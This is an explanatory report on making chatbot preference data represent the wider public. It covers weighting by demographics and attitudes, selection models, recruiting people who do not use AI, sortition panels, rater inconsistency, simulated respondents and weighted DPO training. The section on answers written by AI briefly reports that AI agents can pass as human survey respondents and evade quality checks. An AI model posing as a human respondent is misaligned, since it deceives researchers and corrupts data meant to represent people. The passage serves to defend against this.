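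Comparisons of chatbots have found group differences large enough to change results. In the HUMAINE study (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in conversations on topics they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Some of these differences may come from models with nearly equal scores changing places. Differences between raters can also affect training. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that making preference data more representative shifted models towards values drawn up by a representative panel.

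Demographic weights are worth using, but they leave out a lot. In the labelling studies, most of the variation between people comes from traits other than age, gender, race and education. One is trust in AI, which probably affects both whether people use a chatbot and how they judge its answers.

### Weighting on attitudes and technology use

A developer can reduce selection on unobserved traits by recording more of them. Suppose the difference between older users and non-users comes entirely from trust. Among people who trust chatbots, 80% like the response style, compared with 30% of those who don't. If 20% of older users and 80% of older non-users are distrustful, this produces the original figures of 70% and 40%. About 66% of all older people are then distrustful. Weighting the users to match that share gives

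0.66 × 30% + 0.34 × 80% = 47%

which is the true figure. The correction relies on there being some distrustful users to weight up, and on their judging responses as distrustful non-users would. It also costs precision, because each distrustful user gets a weight of 3.3 within the age group, for a design effect of 2.3.

Pollsters have long used attributes other than demographics to weight samples. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) reports that after demographic weighting, an opt-in sample still differed from a Pew reference survey in volunteering and party affiliation. It therefore considers weighting by behaviour and attitudes too.

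Researchers can weight paid raters on chatbot use itself if some of the raters are non-users. A survey on Prolific, described earlier, found at most eight non-users of generative AI among 115 people aged 65 or over. Weighting those eight up to 77% of the age group would reduce its effective sample size to about 13. They also do online tasks for money, so they may have little in common with most older non-users.

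Reliable population figures for technology use are harder to find than figures for age. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May survey in which 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week. Pew's February figure for people who ever use chatbots was 49%. Part of the difference may come from wording, since people can use a language model inside a search engine without thinking of it as a chatbot. If 60% of users and 40% of non-users prefer A, weighting to 65% users instead of 49% raises the overall preference for A from 50% to 53%. A developer should use the target whose survey question matches the one it asked its raters.

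### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A developer that knows nothing about non-users' judgments can still calculate the lowest and highest possible results. In the example, the true share would be 0.23 × 70% = 16% if no older non-users liked the response style, and 93% if all of them did. Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to an election poll. Chooi reports that the poll's stated error of about 3% grew to about 49% once Dominitz and Manski allowed for uncertainty about how non-respondents leaned.

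Such bounds are usually too wide for a decision, but they show how much of the conclusion depends on assumptions. A sensitivity analysis narrows them by calculating how much non-users would have to differ from users to change the conclusion. The weighted data show 70% of older people in favour. For the true share to fall below half, non-users would have to be at least 20/0.77 = 26 points less favourable than users. A developer who thinks a gap of 10 points is likely and a gap above 20 is implausible would conclude that most older people like the style. That conclusion would be wrong, because the gap in the example is 30 points. The analysis therefore depends on choosing a realistic range of gaps.

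Past errors can help set that range. Meng proposes using data defect correlations from earlier studies as a guide to later ones, and Chooi tested the idea. Applying the average correlation from 2016 to the raw 2024 data reduced the typical error in Trump's vote share from 13 points to 5. Both elections had Trump on the ballot, and Chooi warns that the method worked because their correlations were similar.

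A chatbot developer could compare its users' answers to Pew's questions about AI with the public's, then assume a similar correlation for preferences between responses. This would be a better starting point than assuming no bias, but the correlation depends on the question as well as the group of people. Users may trust chatbots far more than non-users do but prefer the same layouts. Trying several values is therefore safer than applying one as a correction.

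### Selection models

Another approach estimates how people come to be in the data at the same time as how they judge. The best-known version is the Heckman selection model from econometrics. It uses two equations:

a person is in the data if a·s + v > 0

judgment = b·x + e

Here s and x are recorded attributes, a and b are coefficients, and v and e stand for everything unrecorded. If v and e are correlated, people who are unusually likely to appear in the data also judge in an unusual way. When both follow a bell-shaped distribution, and v has a standard deviation of 1, the average judgment among people in the data is

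b·x + r · σₑ · λ(a·s)

where r is the correlation between v and e, σₑ is the standard deviation of e, and λ is a known function that is larger for people who were less likely to appear. Once the model has estimated r, the analyst can remove the second term and use b·x to estimate the average for everyone with those attributes. If r is zero, there is no selection on unobserved traits to correct.

To estimate r reliably, the analyst needs something that affects whether people appear in the data but not how they judge. Randomised payments are a good candidate. In an invented experiment, a developer offers a random half of those it invites £5 to rate responses and the other half £20. With the lower payment, 10% take part and 70% of them favour A. With the higher payment, 30% take part and 62% favour A. The extra people whom the higher payment brought in must have favoured A at a rate of

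(0.30 × 62% − 0.10 × 70%) / 0.20 = 58%

Reluctant people therefore like A less, and the model extrapolates this pattern to the 70% who declined both offers. Chooi reports that Bailey (2024) used randomised methods of this kind to estimate the data defect correlation in a poll. For chatbot data, the invitations have to go to non-users as well, because an experiment among existing users can show how willing raters differ from unwilling ones but not how users differ from non-users.

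Selection models are weakest where they extrapolate to people who did not take part. If judgments aren't distributed as the model assumes, or if a generous payment affects judgments by putting people in a better mood, the correction can be wrong in ways that can't be detected from the data. These models are most credible when a large share of the people invited take part, because less extrapolation is needed.

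### A small sample that includes non-users

Collecting judgments from some non-users replaces these assumptions with measurements. A developer with plenty of judgments from older users lacks only the average for older non-users. If 400 randomly chosen older non-users judge the same responses, the margin of error on their average is about 4.8 points. Non-users make up 77% of older people, so the margin for the whole age group is 3.7 points. More judgments from users, however many, could not remove the original 23-point error.

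A larger dataset can still be more accurate if it covers enough of the population. Meng compares a survey that invites a random 1% of the population and gets answers from 60% of them with a self-reported dataset that covers 80% of the population. The larger dataset is more accurate as long as its data defect correlation is less than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the limit falls to about 13 times. At 23%, the share of older Americans who use chatbots, it is only seven times, and no single company's logs cover that large a share.

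A reference sample can also improve the weights for later questions. If users and non-users with the same level of trust judge responses alike, the developer has some evidence that weighting future user data by trust works. If they still differ, the developer can use the measured gap in the sensitivity analysis. The developer should repeat the comparison for different kinds of response, since trust may explain disagreements about medical advice but not about humour.

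Reference samples have selection problems too. Pew's cumulative response rate is about 3%, and the carefully recruited Axios-Ipsos panel still overestimated vaccination by 4 points. Non-users who agree to spend half an hour judging chatbot responses are probably more curious about AI than those who refuse. This bias is probably much smaller than the error from including no non-users, but its size depends on how the developer recruits them and what it asks them to do.

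## Recruiting people who do not use AI

Pew's figures imply that people aged 65 or over who don't use chatbots make up about 18% of American adults. The Prolific survey described earlier included at most eight such people among its 960 participants. At that rate, a developer would have to screen about 48,000 members of the platform to get judgments from 400 of them, or about 5,800 if it invited only members aged 65 or over.

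### Random samples, opt-in panels and selection by lot

A probability sample can reach people who are offline or have no interest in AI because it starts from a list that covers nearly everyone, usually postal addresses. But most of them ignore the invitation. If a developer got the same 12% response rate as Pew's recruitment survey, and half of those who responded agreed to rate chatbot answers, it would have to invite about 38,000 adults to recruit 400 older non-users.

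Using a standing panel is much faster because its operator has already done the slow, expensive recruiting. Pew's February survey took a week, and if its respondents were representative of the population, about 900 of them were older non-users. Pew's panel isn't for hire, but research companies such as Ipsos sell access to similar ones. However, these panels lose people at every stage of recruitment.

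Opt-in panels with quotas are cheaper and easier to use. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in a month. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 per person and less than £16,000 in all. For the UK and the US, the platform matched samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, which required at least 300 people per country. But age quotas don't bring in non-adopters, as the Prolific survey showed. Opt-in panels also have no meaningful response rate, since nobody knows how many people saw the offer and didn't take part.

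Citizens' assemblies are groups of ordinary people who meet to discuss a public question. Organisers choose the members by sortition, which is selection by lot under quotas. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and a computer then draws the assembly at random from those who volunteer, subject to the quotas. For example, an assembly of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

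The quotas make some volunteers much more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose 240 of 300 volunteers have degrees, but only 14 of the 40 places can go to graduates. Each graduate then has a 6% chance of a place, and each non-graduate has a 43% chance. That inequality is unavoidable, but older selection methods added a lot more. They filled places one at a time while trying not to break a quota later, and almost never chose people whose combination of attributes was hard to fit within the quotas.

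Flanigan and colleagues instead compute a set of possible assemblies that all meet the quotas, and assign each assembly a probability. They choose the probabilities to raise the lowest chance any volunteer has of a place as far as possible, then do the same for the second lowest, and so on. They add assemblies to the set until another would not help, then draw one at random using these probabilities. In the largest of ten real cases, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was 2.6% under the new method, compared with at most 0.03% under the older one.

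Quotas balance only the attributes that organisers record, so volunteers may still differ from people who declined. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem by using public survey data to estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation. A volunteer from a group in which 1% of people accept is then about ten times as likely to be selected as one from a group in which 10% accept. This applies the same correction as an importance weight, but before anyone gives a judgment.

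| | Probability sample | Opt-in panel with quotas | Selection by lot under quotas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can take part | Almost anyone with an address | People who signed up online | Almost anyone with an address who is willing to attend |
| Response | About 3% overall for Pew's panel | Unknown | 70 to 1,727 volunteers, typically from thousands of invitations |
| Number of people | 5,119 in Pew's February survey | 1,500 in PRISM | 20 to 170 in ten assemblies |
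| Time | A week with a standing panel, months without one | A month for PRISM | Usually months |
| Cost per person | High | About £10.50 for PRISM | Usually the highest, because of the meetings |

A standing probability panel is the best source of judgments on pairs of responses, and an opt-in panel is good enough for testing the questions beforehand. Selection by lot suits writing general rules, which benefits from discussion, but an assembly of 40 people is too small to measure preferences. Its margin of error on an evenly split question would be about 15 percentage points even if its members were a simple random sample. With any of the three methods, a developer can treat chatbot use as one more attribute to balance. Half of an American assembly's places would then go to people who don't use chatbots. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applied selection by lot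 to PRISM's existing raters, which balances them but can't add anyone the platform missed.

### How recent projects recruited

PRISM is especially useful because it recorded participants' AI use. Before the rating task, 84% said they had used a language model, either directly or inside another product. The other 16%, about 240 people, had never used one as far as they knew, and 10% of all participants were not familiar with such models at all. The share of non-users was much lower in the 2026 Prolific survey. The questions and countries differ, but non-users are probably becoming harder to find on such platforms. PRISM also missed everyone who doesn't speak English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

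*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools didn't track. They screened people by asking whether they had read news about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. An earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data, even though the researchers tried to explain the subject to participants.

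The filter may have excluded a large part of the public. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but that means about 42% hadn't heard of it. The filter didn't exclude all non-adopters, since people who had read about AI but never tried it could take part. The exclusion would matter less today, when far more people have heard of chatbots.

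For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at rates from $28 to $90 an hour. They wanted the annotators to match each country's users of generative AI, not to represent people who don't use it. Even this target was hard to reach. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35.

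The researchers recruited a second round of people from underrepresented groups, then used Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm to pick 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A balanced subset is easier for others to use than weighted data, but it discards judgments. The Indian subset includes 775 of the 1,192 annotators. Weighting all 1,192 to equal numbers of men and women would have left an effective sample size of about 1,020, but would not have corrected for age and ethnicity as the subset does.

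The balanced American subset still differs greatly from the general population. People aged 46 and over make up 34% of it, whereas people aged 50 and over alone make up 46% of American adults. The education gap is larger: about 41% of the subset had at least started a graduate degree, and only 9% had no education beyond secondary school. The published breakdowns cover education and politics but not AI use, so a developer can't weight the dataset by AI use.

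A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues came much closer to representing the general population. YouGov, a polling company whose panel members sign themselves up, recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same countries, matched by age, gender, education and region. Each person read 20 prompts and chose among four prepared responses to each. This format is easier for people who don't use AI than PRISM's live conversations, because they don't have to operate a chatbot or think of anything to ask it.

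The same survey shows that the responses shown to participants matter as well as who the participants are. The values expressed in 21 models' ordinary English responses matched those of only 41% of participants. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses generated in the usual way contained one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses reflecting diverse values raised this to 60%. If a developer recruits religious older people but shows them four similar secular answers, the developer will learn little about what they want.

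OpenAI's public-input projects had similar gaps. OpenAI reports that most of the teams funded by its grants for democratic input had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how the models behaved. This suggests that online recruitment can bias judgments towards approval. For a later project on its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, but they all had to be able to read English.

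### People who are offline, speak other languages or have disabilities

Postal invitations reach people who are offline, but those people still can't give judgments through a website. Lending them tablets, as Ipsos does, works for people who lack a connection but not for those who find computers confusing. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the rating software that they needed help by video call, and many still finished late or not at all. Those annotators had applied for online work, so people of the same age who do not use AI would probably need more help.

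An interviewer can visit or telephone instead, read the responses aloud and record the choice. The responses then have to be short, because a listener can't look back at the first while hearing the second. PRISM's limit of about 50 words per response would suit this. Interviewers can also influence the answers, since some people may praise the AI to please the interviewer. A developer can check for this by randomly assigning people who could use either method to an interviewer or the website.

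Translating the website isn't enough to include people who speak other languages. Community Alignment collected judgments in five languages, but it gave instructions and required explanations in English so that auditors could check the explanations. That excluded everyone who didn't know basic English and probably made it harder to recruit people with less education. The YouGov survey used professional translators and dropped a few prompts that made no sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test.

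The model also needs to generate responses in the rater's own language. Zhang and colleagues found that some models expressed more traditional values in Hindi than in English. If a developer instead translates English responses into Hindi, Hindi speakers will judge answers that the model might never give them.

Some task designs make it hard for people with disabilities to take part. In PRISM, participants rated responses by moving a slider whose number they couldn't see, which could be very hard for someone who is blind or has limited control of their hands. Larger text, no time limit, and buttons that work with a keyboard and screen reader would let more people take part. Checks that remove slow or inconsistent raters can also remove people with dyslexia or memory problems. The demographic questions that Kirk and colleagues list don't include disability, so users of the dataset can't tell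 how many disabled people took part. Developers should ask about disability and compare how often people with and without disabilities start the task but don't finish it.

### Dividing a budget between groups

Stratified sampling means deciding in advance how many people to recruit from each stratum instead of leaving the numbers to chance. Post-stratification then keeps extra people from a small group from distorting the overall figure. If W is a stratum's share of the population, S is the standard deviation of judgments within it and n is the number of people recruited from it, then

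standard error of the population average = √( Σ W² · S² / n )

Proportional allocation divides the sample among strata according to their shares of the population. Equal allocation recruits the same number of people from every stratum. Neyman allocation minimizes the standard error for a fixed total sample by setting each stratum's sample size n in proportion to W × S, its population share times the standard deviation of its opinions. It recruits more people where opinions vary more, because each person there tells the developer less about the group's average.

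Suppose 1,000 people rate a response from 0 to 100. Chatbot users are 49% of adults, non-users under 65 are 33%, and non-users 65 and over are 18%. Suppose also that the standard deviations of their ratings are 20, 25 and 35 points, respectively. Neyman allocation divides the places in proportion to each group's population share times its standard deviation. These products are 9.8, 8.25 and 6.3, so users get 9.8/24.35 of the places, or 402.

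| Allocation | Users | Non-users under 65 | Non-users 65 and over | Margin of error, all adults | Margin of error, non-users 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 490 | 330 | 180 | 1.55 | 5.1 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 1.53 | 3.8 |
| Neyman | 402 | 339 | 259 | 1.51 | 4.3 |

Equal allocation is the best choice here because it makes the figure for older non-users much more precise and barely affects the figure for all adults. Neyman allocation helps even less when people choose between two responses. The standard deviation is 0.50 in a group that splits evenly and 0.40 in one that splits 80 to 20, so the groups' standard deviations can't differ much unless one group is nearly unanimous.

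This conclusion changes if the strata cost different amounts per person. The most precise allocation for a given budget is then proportional to W × S divided by the square root of the cost per person. Suppose users cost £10 each, younger non-users £40, and older non-users £160 because they need a home visit. With a budget of £50,000, this allocation recruits 951 users, 400 younger non-users and 153 older non-users, and the overall margin of error is 1.4 points. Recruiting equal groups of 238 with the same budget would raise the overall margin to 1.8 points but lower the margin for older non-users from 5.5 points to 4.4.

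If a developer already has thousands of users' judgments of the same responses, collected in the same way, it can spend its whole recruitment budget on non-users. Neyman's rule then splits 1,000 places into 567 for younger non-users and 433 for older ones, which reduces the margin for all adults to about 0.9 points. The developer has to guess the standard deviations in advance whatever the allocation, so a pilot with a few dozen people per stratum is worth its cost.

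### When a non-adopter becomes a novice user

Asking non-adopters to try a chatbot turns them into novice users for the length of the study. They may be impressed that it answers at all, or annoyed by a quirk that regular users have stopped noticing. Training helps people understand the task but makes them less like the population they represent. PRISM began with a short introduction to language models, while Community Alignment gave annotators ten multi-turn practice tasks.

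Even ordinary raters often give unstable answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

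The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real preference, and 14 as preferences that people form on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave a score of 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' classification.

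It is unclear how common such inconsistency is in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues count 20% of similar pairs as inconsistent, meaning the other 80% have gaps under 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with the average gap of 24 points they also report. PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, gives clearer evidence. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and another version 0.

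Unstable answers can bias the result as well as make it noisier. Suppose 30% of older non-users have no preference and choose at random, while 40% of the others prefer response A. The study would then record

0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 50% = 43%

Random choices pull every group towards an even split, so they make groups look more alike than they are. A developer can estimate how many people choose at random by showing some pairs twice, with the order of the responses reversed. People who choose at random contradict themselves half the time, so if everyone else answers consistently, contradictions from 15% of people would suggest that 30% had no preference. A "no preference" option also helps by letting people say so directly.

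Removing inconsistent raters is riskier. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If novices are less consistent than experienced users, this filter would also remove many of the people the developer paid to recruit. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so it isn't obvious that novices would be less consistent. Researchers could test this directly in PRISM, which recorded AI use. It is still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models.

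Consistency checks also miss differences in how people interpret the instructions. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. A non-adopter who has never compared chatbots may interpret the instructions differently from a regular user. Interviewing a few people from each group before the main study about why they chose an answer can reveal these differences.

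To see whether preferences change with practice, a developer can have non-adopters rate some pairs in their first session and again after several weeks of using a chatbot. A randomly chosen half should go without the chatbot in between, because opinions can change for other reasons. Because people drop out of such studies, the developer should also compare the first-session answers of those who come back with the answers of those who don't. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to PRISM, got 530 of the original 1,500 participants to return, and more than two fifths of them lived in the UK or the US.

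A newcomer's first impression helps determine whether they become a regular user, so it should influence how a chatbot answers new users. Judgments made after practice are better evidence of what suits someone who keeps using it. People who will never use a chatbot can judge AI writing as recipients instead of users. A developer can show them an AI-written rejection letter or company message and ask how they would feel about receiving it. This measures the effects that matter most to them and requires no practice.

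### Answers written by AI

Some responses to online surveys may come from AI agents. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) cites work by Westwood (2025) showing that AI agents can pass as human respondents and evade standard quality checks. Human participants can also have a chatbot write their answers. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants not to do this. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks, and treated suspected use of AI tools as one reason for removal.

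AI-written answers are especially damaging in a study of non-adopters because they would reproduce the preferences of existing models in the group that is supposed to correct them, and that group often has the largest weights. Rare groups also attract impostors when a study pays extra for them. In the Prolific survey, fewer than 1% of participants were older non-users. If 1% of a platform's other members falsely claimed to belong to that group, more than half of the people recruited for it would be impostors.

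Attention checks catch careless people, but an AI agent can pass them because it reads every instruction. Consistency checks may even favour the agent over a real novice. Contacting participants offline is safer, for example by mailing an access code to a randomly chosen address or having an interviewer speak to each participant. These methods cost more, but they also reach people who don't use the internet.

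### Simulated respondents

A developer could avoid recruitment by asking a language model to answer as, say, a retired woman without a degree. This costs very little, and researchers have tested it extensively on survey questions with known answers. So far, it has done poorly at showing how groups differ, which is its purpose here.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, compared models with real answers to the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by attributes such as age, sex and education. As a baseline, they predicted the survey's average answer for every group, ignoring demographics completely. The models were more accurate than this baseline in only 7 of 164 combinations of model, question and method. When the researchers repeated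 the comparison within subgroups such as retired people, the models won in 157 of 4,440 cases, or 3.5%.

The baseline has an advantage because it uses the real average, which a developer would know only after running a survey. The researchers' second measure, which doesn't depend on that average, scores how closely the pairs of groups that differ most in the simulation match those that differ most in the survey, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The median score was 0.06. The models varied their answers between groups, but the differences mostly didn't match those in the survey.

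Better models may narrow this gap. Most of the models tested were small open ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, a more capable model from OpenAI, was much better than an old GPT-3 model at reproducing which groups differ, but it was not among the few models that beat the baseline in the overall comparison. Fine-tuning models on German or Mexican survey answers didn't reliably help. On average, fine-tuning on Mexican answers moved models closer to the average Mexican answer but didn't make them better at reproducing differences among Mexicans.

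Adding more detail about each person doesn't solve the problem, at least for small models. Wang had two small models simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Adding the country's name to a person's age and gender raised the typical correlation between real and simulated country averages from about zero to 0.52. Also adding education, income, politics and how often the person used the internet brought no consistent improvement, and the models' predictions for individuals were barely better than chance. Averaging the real answers of neighbouring countries estimated a country's average more accurately than any version of the simulation.

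Simulations can also get each answer roughly right but miss how answers are correlated. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared a model instructed to play members of ten groups with versions fine-tuned on text by those groups. The fine-tuned versions came closer to the groups' answers on single questions, but neither method reproduced the correlations between questions. Weighting by trust in AI depends on such a correlation, between trusting chatbots and liking certain responses.

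Simulation works better when the model has a lot of information from the person it imitates. Wang cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which AI agents built from people's interviews or survey answers predicted their other answers 82% to 86% as consistently as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. But to build such agents, a developer would have to recruit and interview non-users. It could then use the agents to choose response pairs for the next round, and spend its budget for real raters on the pairs where users and non-users seem most likely to disagree.

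## Training on weighted preference data

Once a developer has a weight for each rater, training can use it as a multiplier on the loss. Let ℓ be the loss on one comparison. For a reward model this is −log σ(r(W) − r(L)), where W is the chosen response and L the rejected one, and DPO has its own loss, given earlier. Training then reduces

weighted loss = Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is rater i's weight, ℓᵢ is the average of ℓ over all of that rater's comparisons, and the sums run over raters. Because of the averaging, a rater with two hundred comparisons has no more influence than one with five and the same weight.

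In the first invented example, younger raters supplied 90% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting r(A) − r(B) was +0.62. If the population is half younger and half older people, younger raters get a weight of 0.56 and older raters get 5, and the difference becomes −0.20.

For a chatbot trained with a reward model, these weights affect only the first stage, which trains the reward model. The reinforcement learning that follows uses a set of prompts that the developer has to weight separately. Otherwise, if most of the prompts came from young users, the chatbot trains mostly on young users' questions. DPO has one stage, so a comparison's weight applies to its prompt too.

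### Weights within a batch

Training works through the data in small batches and adjusts the model after each one. A batch that contains a very large weight can cause a much bigger adjustment than other batches. Developers can prevent this by dividing each batch's weighted loss by the sum of its weights.

But this division also weakens the weights. In a batch of one, the weight cancels out. In the severe case described earlier, people 65 and over are 0.5% of the data and need a weight of 46 to reach their 23% share of adults. With batches of 32 comparisons, 85% of batches contain none from older people, and in the rest the division reduces older people's influence. Averaged over all batches, older people get about 10% of the weight instead of 23%. With batches of 512, they get about 21%.

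A developer with large weights should use large batches, or divide every batch's weighted loss by the same constant. The developer can also fill each batch with a fixed share of comparisons from each group.

### Resampling

A developer can change how often each comparison appears in training instead of multiplying its loss by a weight. To choose each comparison, the developer draws a rater with probability proportional to the rater's weight, then picks one of that rater's comparisons at random. The expected loss is the same as with weights.

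*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) explains why the results of weighting and resampling can still differ. With weighting, the model takes rare, very large steps for an underrepresented group, while with resampling it takes frequent steps of ordinary size. If a group makes up a share *a* of the population and a share *f* of the data, its contribution to the mean squared step size is proportional to *a*²/*f* with weighting and to *a* with resampling. The contribution with weighting is therefore *a*/*f* times as large, and *a*/*f* is the group's weight.

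They illustrate this with a simple problem that has two solutions. The better one suits a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, so the group's weight is 6. Training with weights started close to the better solution but jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while training with resampling stayed near the better one. Their stability conditions imply that the largest learning rate at which training stays near the better solution is six times smaller with weights, and that in general it shrinks in proportion to the weight.

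This analysis covers the simplest training method, but developers usually train chatbots with optimisers that rescale each step, so the difference may be smaller in practice. Resampling is still the safer choice for large weights, but it doesn't add information. In the severe case, the 50 older people's comparisons would appear 46 times as often as in the original data, and the model might memorise them.

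### Copying annotations to match the population

Replication is a non-random version of resampling. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) compute post-stratification weights, multiply them by a constant K, and round them. Each annotation's rounded weight is the number of times it appears in the training data. If two thirds of the annotators belong to group A and one third to group B, but the groups are equally large in the population, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. With K = 4/3 these become 1 and 2, so every annotation from group B appears twice.

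Rounding can change each group's share of the data when the scaled weights aren't whole numbers. The weights for American chatbot users were 0.74, 0.80, 1.16 and 2.12, from youngest to oldest. Rounded directly, they become 1, 1, 1 and 2, which gives people 65 and over 19.5% of the data instead of 22.9%. With K = 10 they become 7, 8, 12 and 21, and every age group is within about one percentage point of its target, but the dataset is ten times as large.

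Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets, using twelve real annotations of each to estimate what share of people would call it offensive. They simulated a population in which half the people were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and half were 5 to 30 points more likely. A representative dataset had six annotations per tweet from each type of person. An unbalanced dataset had six from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type. The adjusted dataset had the same annotations but included those three twice. A second unbalanced dataset had nine from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on each dataset with five random seeds and tested it on 500 other tweets.

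Copying improved calibration, meaning that the model's predicted probability more closely matched the share of annotators who call a tweet offensive. The model trained on adjusted data did about as well as the one trained on representative data. The models trained on unbalanced data did worse, and their errors grew as the two types of people differed more.

F1, a standard measure of classification accuracy, hardly differed between the datasets. It depends only on whether the model labels each tweet correctly, and an unbalanced group of annotators often produces the same majority label as a balanced one. Suppose 80% of people would call a tweet offensive, including 60% of one type and 100% of the other. In the first unbalanced dataset, the expected share is 73%, so the label is still "offensive". Similarly, if weighting chatbot preference data changes how many people prefer a response but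 rarely changes which response wins, a measure that only counts winners will show little effect.

Copying did not help when the researchers repeated the test with hate speech, which made up only 17% of the labels. The adjusted model performed about as well as the unbalanced ones. When each type was 10 to 20 points away from the average, all of these models were better calibrated than the one trained on representative data. Eckman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rarity of hate speech. When they kept only ambiguous tweets, which 40% to 60% of annotators had put in the category, the adjusted data did better than the unbalanced data for hate speech too.

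The simulation shows that a correction to the data can carry through training to the model's predictions. It doesn't test whether the correction would work for non-adopters, because the missing simulated annotators had the same opinions as those of their type who were present.

### An experiment with chatbot preferences

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* is the most direct test of population weights in chatbot training. Sana, Wu and Wells used DPO to train Llama models on PRISM data, which after preparation contained 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age based on the American adult population. They used Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm for citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 raters, the largest that could meet the quotas.

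They trained one model only on the 5,737 comparisons from the panel the lottery picked, and a second on comparisons from all the raters, weighting each rater by their chance of being on the panel. Every possible panel meets the quotas, so the weighted data meet them too. They trained a third model on all the data without weights, and a fourth on data from 230 people in a US sample that PRISM's creators had already matched to the population.

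To compare the models, the researchers used the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, which members of the American public had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the answers of the four trained models and the untrained one by how well they followed the principle. It ranked each set of answers five times, in a different order each time. The table gives results for the largest model (8 billion parameters). The average score is the average number of other models that a model's answers beat, from 0 to 4.

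| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes over the data | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The weighted model won 52.0% of direct comparisons with the unweighted model (95% confidence interval: 50.6% to 53.4%), and the panel model won 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%). The five models ranked in the same order at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

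### Why the panel did better than the weights

The large difference between the panel and the weights is puzzling, because in theory they have the same goal. For one panel, the training loss is the average of its members' losses. If πᵢ is rater i's chance of being on the panel, the average loss over all possible panels is

Σ πᵢ · ℓᵢ / 145

The chances add up to 145, so this is exactly the weighted loss with wᵢ = πᵢ.

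The weighted model didn't have fewer effective raters either. The chances πᵢ sum to 145 and none is larger than 1, so Σπᵢ² is at most 145. Kish's formula therefore gives an effective sample size of 145²/Σπᵢ², which is at least 145. If anything, the weighted data should be more informative than a single panel.

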